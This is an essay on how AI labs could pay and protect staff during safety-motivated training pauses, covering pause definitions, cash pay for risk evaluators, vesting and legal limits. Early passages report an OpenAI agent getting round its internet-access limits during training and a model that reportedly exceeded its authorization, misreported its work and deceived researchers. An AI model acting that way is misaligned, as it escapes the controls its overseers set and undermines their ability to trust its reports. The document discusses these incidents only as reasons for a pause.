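On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Even if that hold began two weeks before the announcement, it lasted only about 24 days. It seems right not to compensate staff for pauses this short, because a company that owed them large sums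 each time would probably pause less often.

The September halt was much broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, calls the training halt brief and says that OpenAI had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether the halt lasted a month. If it did, it should count as a pause, because OpenAI stopped most of its frontier work for an obvious safety reason.

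GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. That could describe a safety problem or a product that wasn't ready. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, which makes safety the more natural reading.

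OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Under the words "or a replacement", the pause ended that day, after 17 to 47 days, depending on which day in October OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1. It would never have ended if those words had been left out. A large payment to all staff would seem wrong here, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and the replacement came within weeks. The researchers who raised the concerns need protection mainly from being dismissed for raising them.

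In both cases, a few days could decide whether anyone gets paid. If the example lab owed $18 billion on day 30 and nothing on day 29, its executives would have a strong incentive to restart on day 29. Letting the payment build up daily after day 30 would mostly remove that incentive.

### Anthropic's delay in Amodei's own words

Several accounts call Anthropic's delay a pause. One is *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which reproduces the key passage from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei doesn't use the word "pause" in that passage. He writes that Anthropic "delayed" the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Earlier in the essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI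 development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before the essay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus of 26 October described a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. Investors who bought at the $83 listing price could already have known about it, which is another reason not to treat the jump on 30 November as their reaction to the delay. The timing also creates a problem for any scheme that compares share prices before and after a pause, because Anthropic's shares had no market price when it decided on the delay.

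The reason for the delay could also cause a dispute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) mentions protecting intellectual property alongside the weights, and a company could want to protect its intellectual property for purely commercial reasons. The definition should specify whether guarding against theft counts as safety. It probably should count, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

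On that basis, Anthropic's delay was a pause, but paying everyone a large fixed sum would have been a mistake. Staff suffered no visible loss, and the delay may have had little effect on AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. So the scheme should pay only if staff also suffer a loss.

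Raising the minimum to 90 days would exclude all four cases, unless Anthropic extends its delay by several more weeks. But a lab could lose much of its technical staff in three months. It might be better to protect jobs and vesting from the first day and save large payments for long pauses.

The minimum length also works badly for routine waiting periods. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland expects that rule to slow things down more than the pretraining delay would, if Anthropic kept to it while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, but no single wait would reach the 30-day minimum. Amodei also wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, each of which could count as a pause under the sample definition. The definition should therefore exclude waits that apply to every new model.

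### How a company could avoid paying

The easiest way is to avoid the word. Axios notes that the frontier AI companies have settled on the blander term "pacing". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". If a contract promised money in the event of a "pause" and left the word undefined, Anthropic could argue that it had only delayed a training run, and could quote its chief executive's opposition to pausing from the essay that announced the delay. A definition based on what stopped, and for how long, prevents that argument. But a company could still avoid paying in other ways:

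- It could avoid setting firm dates, since nobody can measure a delay without a planned date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.
- It could blame a shortage of chips or a disappointing product.
- It could stop for 29 days, train for one, and stop again. Counting the total number of days stopped in any 12 months would deal with this.
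- It could simply say nothing. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei described the cost in a post on X only in October. At around four months, that was longer than any of the halts in the table.
- It could change its own safety rules. If the trigger had depended on a model reaching the "critical" level in OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company could have moved the line in August, when it was rewriting that document. A contract should fix the version it refers to.

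Staff would have the opposite incentive. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was just the natural gap between finishing one set of models and starting the next. Employees who stood to gain from a pause could present any such gap as one. They could also cite a single safety memo to explain a launch that was late for other reasons, or even raise a false alarm. To determine the reason for a delay, the auditor could ask whether the company would have gone ahead on the planned date if nobody had raised a safety concern.

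Both sides would have less room to argue if the company gave the auditor its training and release schedule every quarter, before any dispute arose. The auditor would log every later change and compare the schedule with records of which computers were training which models. A company could still pad its schedule, but doing so routinely would confuse its own staff and investors.

### Who should declare a pause

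Executives can act fastest and know the most, and all four halts in the table were the companies' own decisions. But if only executives could declare a pause, they would also decide whether the company owed its staff billions. Formal statements to investors offer some protection. Tech Trenches is scornful of Anthropic's delay but accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

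A disinterested board is better placed to make the decision, but it still depends on executives for information. Toner's complaint that Altman had withheld information from OpenAI's board shows how badly this dependence can turn out. A board can order a pause without knowing exactly which training runs are under way, but it would find it much harder to tell whether executives had quietly begun or ended a pause.

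That is a job for an outside auditor. Amodei says the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down is to embed evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, but Tech Trenches reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

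An auditor who only confirms dates and reasons would need less access than one who judges whether a model is dangerous. But the company shouldn't choose the auditor alone, because accountants in an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore readily sided with the company they imagined had hired them. Staff could have a veto.

A government order would be the hardest trigger to relabel or fake, so an insurer might prefer it. But the bar for an order could be very high. A draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The risk had to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Tech Trenches. In his November essay, Amodei supports a broader power to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable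 risk to the public. A scheme that required a government order would have paid nothing in any of the four cases.

The most workable arrangement is probably to let either the executives or a disinterested board start a pause, and to count any government halt as a pause automatically. If staff claim that the company has paused without admitting it, the auditor should decide whether the facts fit the definition. But the auditor shouldn't decide when the pause ends. Toner argued in August that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing the length of a delay in advance, and judging whether a lab has met those standards requires the kind of knowledge Tyre wants on the board.

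## Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash. He argued that nearly everyone whose job included warning of danger also held equity, and that companies could avoid this conflict of interest by changing how they paid a fairly small group.

An evaluator who owns no shares loses nothing when the share price falls, so the lab doesn't have to estimate the fall, define what counts as a pause or hire an auditor to confirm that a pause happened. But Scholl's brief proposal didn't cover what to do about the shares evaluators already own, which account for two thirds of the example employee's loss.

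### Converting the pay

The lab first needs a list of its risk evaluators. New hires on the list are the easy case because the lab can pay them entirely in cash, so they never build up shares. Matching the example employee's $400,000 salary plus $1 million in vesting shares would take $1.4 million a year in cash.

Converting only future grants would achieve very little for existing evaluators. The example employee's old shares would keep vesting, and after three years the employee would own all $9 million. A 40% fall would then cost them $3.6 million, the same as before. So the lab also has to replace the $3 million in unvested shares with cash, payable when those shares would have vested. It would probably need each person's consent, since the grants are already part of their contracts.

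The employee owns the $6 million in vested shares, so the lab has to buy them or help the employee sell them. If neither is possible yet, the employee could stay out of decisions about whether to release a model until the shares are sold.

Evaluators could also profit from a pause by moving to a job that pays in shares while the price is low. Suppose an evaluator joins a research team just after the share price has fallen 40% and receives a standard $3 million grant. At the lower price, the grant buys two thirds more shares, which would be worth $5 million if the price recovered. Making former evaluators wait a year or two after any pause before they receive new shares would remove most of that gain. It would also make people more reluctant to become evaluators, a problem that one participant in the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal raised.

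### What it costs

Replacing each person's $1 million a year of vesting shares with cash costs the example lab $300 million a year for its 300 evaluators, or $5 billion a year for all 5,000 staff.

Another participant in the 2024 discussion estimated that replacing equity with cash for a thousand staff would cost $600 million a year, assuming that mid-level engineers and researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000, about two thirds of it in equity. Others replied that few staff work on evaluations, and that OpenAI could almost certainly raise another $600 million a year if it wanted to. At the estimated rate of $600,000 per person, replacing the equity of 300 evaluators would have cost $180 million a year. Equity pay has since risen, and at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million per employee, the same change would cost $450 million a year.

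| What the lab converts | 300 evaluators | All 5,000 staff | Loss each person still bears if the price falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares and future grants | $300m a year | $5bn a year | $2.4m |
| Vested shares as well | a further $1.8bn, once | a further $30bn, once | none |

These figures overstate what the lab gives up, because it keeps the shares it would otherwise have handed over and can sell them to investors. But if it keeps the shares and then pauses, it owes each evaluator $3 million in cash, in place of shares that would have been worth only $1.8 million. Across 300 evaluators the difference is $360 million, which is the part of the loss from the pause that shareholders bear instead of the evaluators. The lab would also have to find the cash while its revenue might be falling. It could avoid most of this by selling the shares as soon as it converts the pay to cash.

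### Buying out the shares evaluators already own

Without a buyout, the evaluators would together still lose $720 million in a pause. Removing that loss would cost the lab $1.8 billion, though it would again receive shares it can resell. Real holdings may be much bigger. If 300 people each held the average for Anthropic's staff when the company listed, they would have about $13 billion in total, counting both vested and unvested holdings, although that average is well above what a typical employee has.

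A listed lab may not need to buy evaluators' shares, since they can sell on the open market once their lock-up ends, and the lab could seek an earlier end date for them. A private lab could give evaluators priority in its tender offers, but it would have to lift the usual limits on how much staff can sell. Anthropic's 2025 offer let staff sell 20% of their holding. An evaluator who sold 20% of their remaining shares every year would still have about a third of the original holding after five years.

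The lab should set the dates of staff share sales well in advance. Evaluators see test results before investors do, so an evaluator who sold shares the week before recommending a pause would appear to have traded on inside information, and might have done so.

Buyouts can also shift control of the company, because some shares carry votes. In April 2024 Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, whether he was trying to reduce what he stood to lose from a pause, for example by converting equity into cash. Karnofsky (2024) replied, in the discussion of *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, that his wife didn't plan to sell all her equity, partly because it had important voting rights. The same could apply to evaluators, on a smaller scale. If the most cautious employees sell their voting shares, colleagues who want to keep building have a larger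 say in shareholder votes. Karnofsky also thought selling would make little difference to his conflict of interest, since he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president.

### The exchange rate

Many staff would refuse a dollar in cash for each dollar of shares, even though it sounds fair, because they would give up any later rise in the share price. Anthropic's shares rose from $25.91 in April 2026 to $83 in November. Someone who swapped $3 million of unvested shares for the same amount in cash in April would have missed a $6.6 million gain by the listing.

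If the example employee thinks $1 million of shares is as likely to double as to halve, they expect it to become $1.25 million on average, and might want that much cash in exchange. Paying that to 300 evaluators would cost $375 million a year. But most people would accept somewhat less than the expected value in return for certainty, particularly if nearly all their wealth is in one company and they can't easily sell. It's unclear which effect is larger. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought founders pay in equity because it costs them less than cash. If that's because staff overvalue the shares, replacing shares with cash will be expensive.

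Employers can offer staff cash in place of stock. The Information reports that Amazon planned to let many of its US corporate staff take a quarter less stock the following year in exchange for more cash. Amazon made this optional, which wouldn't work well for risk evaluators. Those who expected the shares to fall would take the cash, leaving the evaluators with the most faith in the company holding shares while they judged whether its models were safe. Cash pay should therefore be a condition of the role.

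The lab could give evaluators units in a fund that invests outside AI instead of fixed cash. The evaluators would still share in stock market growth, so they might ask for a smaller premium. Altman's early idea of giving OpenAI's researchers equity in Y Combinator had a similar purpose. Scholl would prefer people with influence over risk assessments to sell AI-linked shares in general, but he concedes in the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that this is difficult because AI is so closely tied to the rest of the market.

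Stock options need a separate rule. Paying holders only what they would gain by exercising their options today would underpay them, because the share price may still rise before the options expire.

### Objections to cash pay

#### A warning that costs nothing may carry less weight

In the 2024 discussion, one participant who favoured cash described what they thought was the best objection to it. An evaluator with as much equity as everyone else loses money by raising the alarm, so colleagues have more reason to believe them. Someone else replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, preferably by rules agreed beforehand, regardless of what the warning cost the evaluator. The first participant agreed in principle but didn't expect companies to work that way.

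A warning from an evaluator with equity deserves more weight than one from an evaluator paid in cash, but evaluators with equity may also stay silent about more dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash flag 18 of the dangerous models and 16 of the 80 safe ones. Evaluators with equity are slower to object, and flag 12 dangerous models and 4 safe ones. Their warnings are right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for evaluators paid in cash, but they miss eight dangerous models instead of two. The real differences could be smaller. Still, a lab that cares most about catching dangerous models should accept somewhat less credible warnings.

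One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that equity makes a safety warning more persuasive inside the company, because an evaluator who holds shares can tell colleagues that they have the same financial stake. Outsiders, however, struggle to tell what is in the company's interest. Many already believe that lab staff talk about extinction because it's good for business, so they are more likely to trust someone with no shares.

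#### Colleagues may stop trusting them

Paying evaluators differently could also make them seem like outsiders. If they recommended a pause at the example lab, they would lose nothing while the other 4,700 employees lost a combined $16.9 billion, so some resentment would be understandable. Researchers might also become less open with evaluators about what a model can do, which would make evaluations worse. Nobody seems to have measured this at an AI lab. Protecting the jobs and vesting of other technical staff would probably help, since evaluators would no longer be the only people with some protection.

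#### Lower pay drives people elsewhere

Scholl wanted to change the form of evaluators' pay, but a lab that did this could easily end up paying them less. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, worries that lower pay for safety roles would deter researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. He thinks this describes many strong AI researchers.

Wall Street has tried something close to this. In the early 2000s, US regulators stopped banks from using investment banking revenue to pay the analysts who rated companies' shares, because they suspected the analysts of favouring the banks' clients. Star analysts then left investment banks at a rate of 11.8% a year, up from 5.1%, while the rate at other firms didn't change, according to the Rotman School of Management. *Regulations and Brain Drain*, the study behind those figures, found that the departing stars'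 forecasts and recommendations had been more informative than those of the analysts who stayed to cover the same companies. At the example lab, the same rates would mean about 35 of the 300 evaluators leaving each year instead of 15.

But the analysts' total pay also fell. According to a summary in the Cato Institute's *Regulations and Brain Drain*, top analysts' annual pay in 2008 was about a quarter of its 2000 peak. The financial crisis and the end of the internet bubble must have caused some of that fall, but the fall was large enough to explain why people left. So the episode is a good argument for matching evaluators' total pay to that of their colleagues, and a weaker one against paying them in cash.

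#### Salary depends on the employer too

Paying safety staff in cash removes the loss they would take from a pause, but not the fear of dismissal. An evaluator paid $1.4 million a year in cash can still lose that income by annoying their manager, a point Carlsmith makes about his own position. An evaluator who has swapped $3 million in unvested shares for future cash payments could forfeit those as well. The lab would need to guarantee the payments to anyone it dismisses without good cause. It could also set the money aside in a separate account, in case a long pause leaves it short of cash.

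### Why Carlsmith accepted equity

When Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he gave unusually detailed reasons for keeping his Anthropic shares (Carlsmith 2025). Scholl had asked why he was comfortable with equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

He agreed that the conflict was real, writing that equity could bias an evaluator's judgement and let shareholders gain from choices that are bad for the world. He thought the problem was worst among leaders, who have more equity and more influence.

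But he didn't want to turn down that much money lightly. He could give a lot of it away, and he thought that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their equity. He also said openly that he wanted some of it for himself. It would help his family and give him security and the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and sell it or give it up later if his role or the situation changed. Meanwhile, he would try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see the shares lose value.

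This is a reasonable personal plan, but it would make a poor company policy. It relies on the person with a conflict of interest to notice when the conflict has become serious. Giving up the shares also gets harder as their value rises. Carlsmith separated what he should do from what labs should do, and said he was unsure which pay policy would be best overall.

Giving the money to charity wouldn't remove the conflict either. Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the company adds three dollars for every dollar early employees donate, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for every dollar later employees donate, on up to a quarter. Suppose the example employee qualified for the early terms and pledged half of their $9 million. Charities would receive $18 million, and a 40% fall in the share price would cut that by $7.2 million. An altruistic employee might mind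 this more than their own loss. A lab that converted equity into cash would also have to decide whether to keep matching donations, because ending the match could cost committed donors more than the conversion.

A third employee said that equity hardly affected him. He didn't notice himself thinking about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the experiments on auditors and on the motorcycle lawsuit support that reply. But the employee also suggested that his social circle and his stable, high-status job biased him far more than his shares did. He may be right. The auditors were biased even with no money at stake, so cash pay wouldn't have removed their bias.

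### How banks and auditors separate pay

Banks have a similar problem with staff who check the risks that traders and lenders take. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of regulators that later became the Financial Stability Board, published *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The document called for banks to pay risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and to keep front-line managers from influencing that pay. It also warned that paying risk staff too little might leave banks with less capable people who have less authority.

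Article 92 of the EU's banking directive (*Title VII Prudential Supervision*) similarly ties the pay of control staff to the objectives of their own jobs, regardless of how the areas they control perform. A board-level committee directly oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

Neither text bans risk staff from owning shares in the bank. This matters less at a bank with many businesses, where one loan officer's bad decisions may barely affect the share price. At a lab, most of the share price depends on the models that evaluators check. A lab that applied the banking principle would probably have to restrict staff share ownership more than banks do.

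Rules for auditors are much stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars US accounting firms, the staff it covers and their immediate families from investing directly in companies the firms audit. They can hold a small stake in a diversified fund that owns shares in those companies. The rules are partly meant to reassure outsiders. Under the SEC's *Final Rule*, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt their impartiality, even if the auditor is in fact impartial.

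The EU's code for developers of advanced AI is closer to the banking approach. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes, among its examples of a healthy risk culture, incentives and independence that encourage staff to assess risks without bias. One way to comply is to have risk overseen by a senior executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. The code doesn't mention cash or shares. The European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

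Competition for staff may stop a lab from changing its pay on its own. The Financial Stability Forum expected that banks that changed their pay first would eventually have to return to the industry's usual practice. The Financial Stability Board later found that progress was uneven even with pressure from regulators, with banks generally ahead of insurers and asset managers.

### Whether separation changes behaviour

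The closest experiment, *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009), supports paying in cash. Participants acted as members of the board committee that oversees a company's auditor, and their pay tracked the wealth of current shareholders, the wealth of future shareholders, or neither. Those paid like current shareholders favoured biased reports that helped current shareholders, those paid like future shareholders favoured the opposite bias, and those whose pay tracked neither were the most objective.

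Another experiment, with real audit committee members, suggests the opposite. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012) gave 56 of them a written case in which managers disagreed with the auditor, and asked them to imagine being paid only in cash, mostly in short-term stock options, or mostly in long-term ones. Long-term options made them more likely to side with the auditor, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support*. A plausible reason is that false accounts tend to be discovered, and long-term shareholders lose money when they are. Evaluators with long-dated shares might similarly worry about an accident that would ruin the lab. But a pause would almost certainly cost them money, while the accident might never happen, and in a bad enough catastrophe they would hardly care what their shares were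 worth.

Both experiments used artificial decisions, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a real reform at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also rechecked a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year paid auditors partly for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

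The same auditors reported more honestly at plants in the reformed scheme than at their other plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. However, the researchers introduced the changes together and couldn't separate the effect of the flat fee from that of the checks. A lab that only switched its evaluators to cash would copy a small part of the reform, since the lab would still hire them and decide what they worked on. Asking outsiders to repeat a random fifth of evaluations without notice would bring the lab closer to the full reform.

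Honest evaluations also have to affect decisions. After the financial crisis, US law required banks above a certain size to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* compared banks covered by the requirement with those that weren't, and found no effect on how much risk they took. The study didn't examine how banks paid the people in these roles, but it suggests that making evaluators independent may not be enough to make a lab take fewer risks. Scholl's proposal would do little if executives with billions in equity could ignore what the evaluators told them.

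### How staff and managers could get round it

Staff could exploit a rule that depends on job titles. When the share price is rising, evaluators have a reason to leave the list of staff paid in cash, and a manager could help by calling them researchers while they keep writing risk assessments. When it is falling, researchers have a reason to join the list and lock in cash at the old price. Allowing conversions only on fixed dates, at the average share price over the previous few months, would make it less profitable to time a switch. The average should cover a period long enough to smooth out slumps like Anthropic's in November.

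Staff could also buy the company's shares themselves, which is easy once it is listed. People can ignore a ban on holding shares, as many did at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The US regulator ordered an independent review of the firm, carried out by Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues (2000), which found widespread violations (CNN, 2000). More than 86% of the firm's partners had broken the independence rules, and six of its eleven top managers, or members of their families, held shares they shouldn't have (Los Angeles Times, 2000). The firm's leaders replied that its audit quality hadn't suffered and that most violations involved accountants who weren't working for the client concerned (Los Angeles Times, *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*).

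The firm then spent $25 million upgrading its compliance system, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Senior staff had to enter their own and their families' investments within five days of buying them, and the system alerted them to conflicts, according to Financial Planning's *Funds Advised to Review Accountants*. A lab's system should cost far less, because it would track only shares in the lab, its rivals and its main partners, instead of thousands of clients. It should cover spouses and any bets against the lab's shares, since an evaluator who had made such a bet would profit from a pause. Ordinary index funds should be exempt. Funds that track MSCI's global indices now own some Anthropic shares, but banning staff from holding these funds would achieve almost nothing.

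Informal promises are the hardest to police. A manager could tell an evaluator, without putting anything in writing, that the company will "look after" them with a large share grant once they move to another team. Even without a promise, people may try to please a future employer. Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that analysts who cover banks began the year with more optimistic forecasts for a bank that might later hire them than for other banks. The pattern grew stronger after reforms separated analysts' pay from investment banking, so the reforms hadn't removed the incentive to please a future employer. A lab could limit the shares anyone receives in their first two years after leaving an evaluation role, and have the outside auditor check those grants. It could do much less about an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a rival.

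## Keeping pay and vesting going during a halt

Paying in cash suits a few hundred risk evaluators. For the thousands of other staff who could undo a pause by leaving, a lab could more cheaply promise that nobody will lose their job, salary or vesting during the pause. Their shares could still fall in price, but they would have less reason to leave immediately.

### Notice, new roles and paid leave

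*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post that cites the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, proposes a plan like this. Its author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how AI labs govern themselves. The post focuses mainly on the people who train frontier models. They have high status and long-standing contacts, so they could turn colleagues against a pause. If they left for a rival, their skills and inside knowledge might help it reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A lab that expects to lose these people has a strong reason never to pause.

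The post recommends that labs warn staff early, perhaps by running an internal prediction market and issuing a notice if a pause looks likely within a year. Labs should also keep an up-to-date plan for reorganising the company, so that fewer people have nothing to do. Unhappy staff could take paid time off throughout the pause, even if it lasted several years.

Warning staff early costs little, but it is awkward for a listed company. The odds in an internal prediction market would be inside information, and a leak could move the share price before the company had decided whether to pause. Tyre proposes telling people when they join that the company expects to pause at some point, which avoids most of this problem.

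One reply to the post suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if the company paused. The same commenter conceded that the right safety work would depend on what had caused the pause. Another commenter thought the change would be easier than it sounds, because software companies reorganise often and only the researchers would need new projects, while the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before.

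OpenAI has moved staff between projects quickly before. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents and encouraged staff to switch temporarily to improving ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. A safety pause would instead move people away from ChatGPT, the company's main product. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety and security work in 2026 is a closer precedent, though it involved only a small part of the workforce.

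A more sceptical reply argued that paying researchers to wait helps only while they are scarce. Tens of thousands of people could learn the work if companies wanted them, and AI systems that do research could replace some of the missing staff. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making such automation the core of the company's business plan. Experienced staff would probably still matter a lot over a 12-month pause, but several years of paid leave might achieve much less.

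The salaries are affordable. If a fifth of the example lab's staff took a year's leave, their salaries would cost $400 million. Paying every Anthropic employee $400,000 for a year would cost about $2.1 billion, and thezvi says the company has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, would be a much bigger burden in a long pause.

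### What stops vesting

Share awards can carry conditions based on service, performance or the market price, as the sample prospectus wording in Cooley's *Executive compensation* illustrates. Under a service condition, anyone who stays employed normally keeps vesting, whatever the company is or isn't training. So a promise of continued vesting is mainly a promise not to dismiss people or suspend their schedules. It has to deal with three situations:

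- **Dismissal.** US employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and the unvested shares go with the job. New hires still inside a cliff would lose everything, a problem OpenAI will avoid by dropping its own.
- **Unpaid leave.** Many share plans stop the vesting clock during it. The lab would have to change the plan or keep people on paid leave.
- **Performance conditions.** An award that depends on a model launch or a revenue target could fail because of the pause. RSUs at private companies often require a stock market listing too, so a pause that delayed the listing could hold up shares that staff had otherwise earned. Extending each deadline by the length of the pause would deal with both.

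For the example employee, continued vesting saves $0.6 million of a $4.2 million loss. The year's shares were worth $1 million before the pause, but the employee still bears the 40% fall in their price because the promise covers only the number of shares. Continued vesting saves three times as much for someone the lab would otherwise have dismissed, because that person keeps three years' unvested shares instead of one year's.

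| Fall in share price | Saved if the employee would have missed a year's vesting | Saved if the lab would have dismissed the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.0m of a $1.0m loss | $3.0m of a $3.0m loss |
| 10% | $0.9m of $1.8m | $2.7m of $3.6m |
| 40% | $0.6m of $4.2m | $1.8m of $5.4m |
| 70% | $0.3m of $6.6m | $0.9m of $7.2m |

These figures leave out salary, which would add $400,000 to the loss of someone on unpaid leave for the year. The promise helps newer staff more. Someone with $3 million in unvested shares and nothing vested would lose all $3 million if the lab dismissed them and the price fell 40%. Keeping their job would save $1.8 million of that.

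### Topping up the shares

A lab could also give staff extra shares to make up for the lower price. After a 40% fall, the example employee's $3 million in unvested shares is worth $1.8 million. Restoring the original value takes $1.2 million in new shares, which increases the number of shares by two thirds. If the price falls by a fraction d, the employee needs d / (1 − d) extra shares for each one they hold. A 10% fall requires 11% more shares, and a 70% fall requires 233% more.

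Topping up everyone at the example lab would cost shareholders $6 billion at the new price, while topping up only the 300 evaluators would cost $360 million. The lab wouldn't need cash, because it could issue new shares, but each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company. The employee would still be $2.4 million worse off because their vested shares would have lost value.

The top-up is more useful for keeping staff than for making them financially indifferent to a halt, because it restores the full $3 million that a rival would have to replace.

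But if the price then recovers, the topped-up shares are worth $5 million, and the employee is $2 million better off than if the company had never paused. An evaluator who expected the price to drop briefly and recover would have a financial reason to recommend a pause.

To avoid this, the lab could top up each year's shares only when they vest. Suppose the share price is at 60% of its old level on the first vesting date, 80% on the second and back to normal on the third. The lab would add $400,000, then $200,000, then nothing, for a total of $600,000 instead of $1.2 million. The employee would still receive the intended $1 million each year. The lab would also need to limit top-ups to falls that the pause plausibly caused. Otherwise, it would be guaranteeing the share price against falls with other causes too.

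#### Stock options

Topping up shares doesn't help an employee whose options have lost their immediate value, such as someone who can buy at $70 when the share price has fallen from $83 to $49.80. The lab could "reprice" the option by lowering its exercise price to $49.80. The employee would gain nothing immediately, but if the shares returned to $83, the option would be worth $33.20 instead of $13.

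A fairer swap would give the employee 39 repriced options for every 100 old ones, which would produce the same gain as the old options if the share price fully recovered. Listed companies usually need shareholders' approval to reprice options unless the share plan already allows it, so a lab should settle this before it needs to pause. Most of Anthropic's options probably wouldn't need repricing, because their average exercise price is so low.

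People who leave a company often have only about three months to exercise their vested options. Someone dismissed during a pause could have to pay for shares they can't yet sell, or give up options that might recover later. Allowing several years would help, although some options lose their favourable US tax treatment if the holder exercises them more than three months after leaving. The longer period should apply only to people the lab dismisses. If it applied to everyone, staff could join a rival during the pause and keep their options.

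### What California law leaves of paid leave

Some employers use paid leave to keep people away from competitors. Under "garden leave", which is common in British finance, someone who resigns stays home on full pay during a notice period, often several months long, and can't start a new job until it ends.

A contract that made a researcher wait a year after resigning before starting another job would very probably fail in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from working in their profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has treated such terms as void even if the employee signed them elsewhere. A shorter compulsory notice period could also be open to challenge.

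An employer can still forbid staff to work for a competitor while it employs them. Someone on paid leave is still an employee, so they can't spend the year training models for a rival. But they can resign and join the rival the next day. Trade secret law stops them from taking code or confidential methods, but not from using their general skill and experience. California courts have also refused to block a job move just because the person would find it hard not to use what they know.

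A lab that halts has to make staying worth more than leaving. A rival that matches an employee's salary only has to replace their unvested shares. The prospect of losing those shares may be enough to keep employees whom rivals aren't trying hard to hire, but not a researcher whom Meta would offer a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The lab could hold back part of the leave pay until the person returns to work. Rewarding people for staying is legally safer than taking back pay they have already earned if they join a competitor. California courts may treat taking back earned pay as another way of stopping people from working.

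### How the promise could be abused

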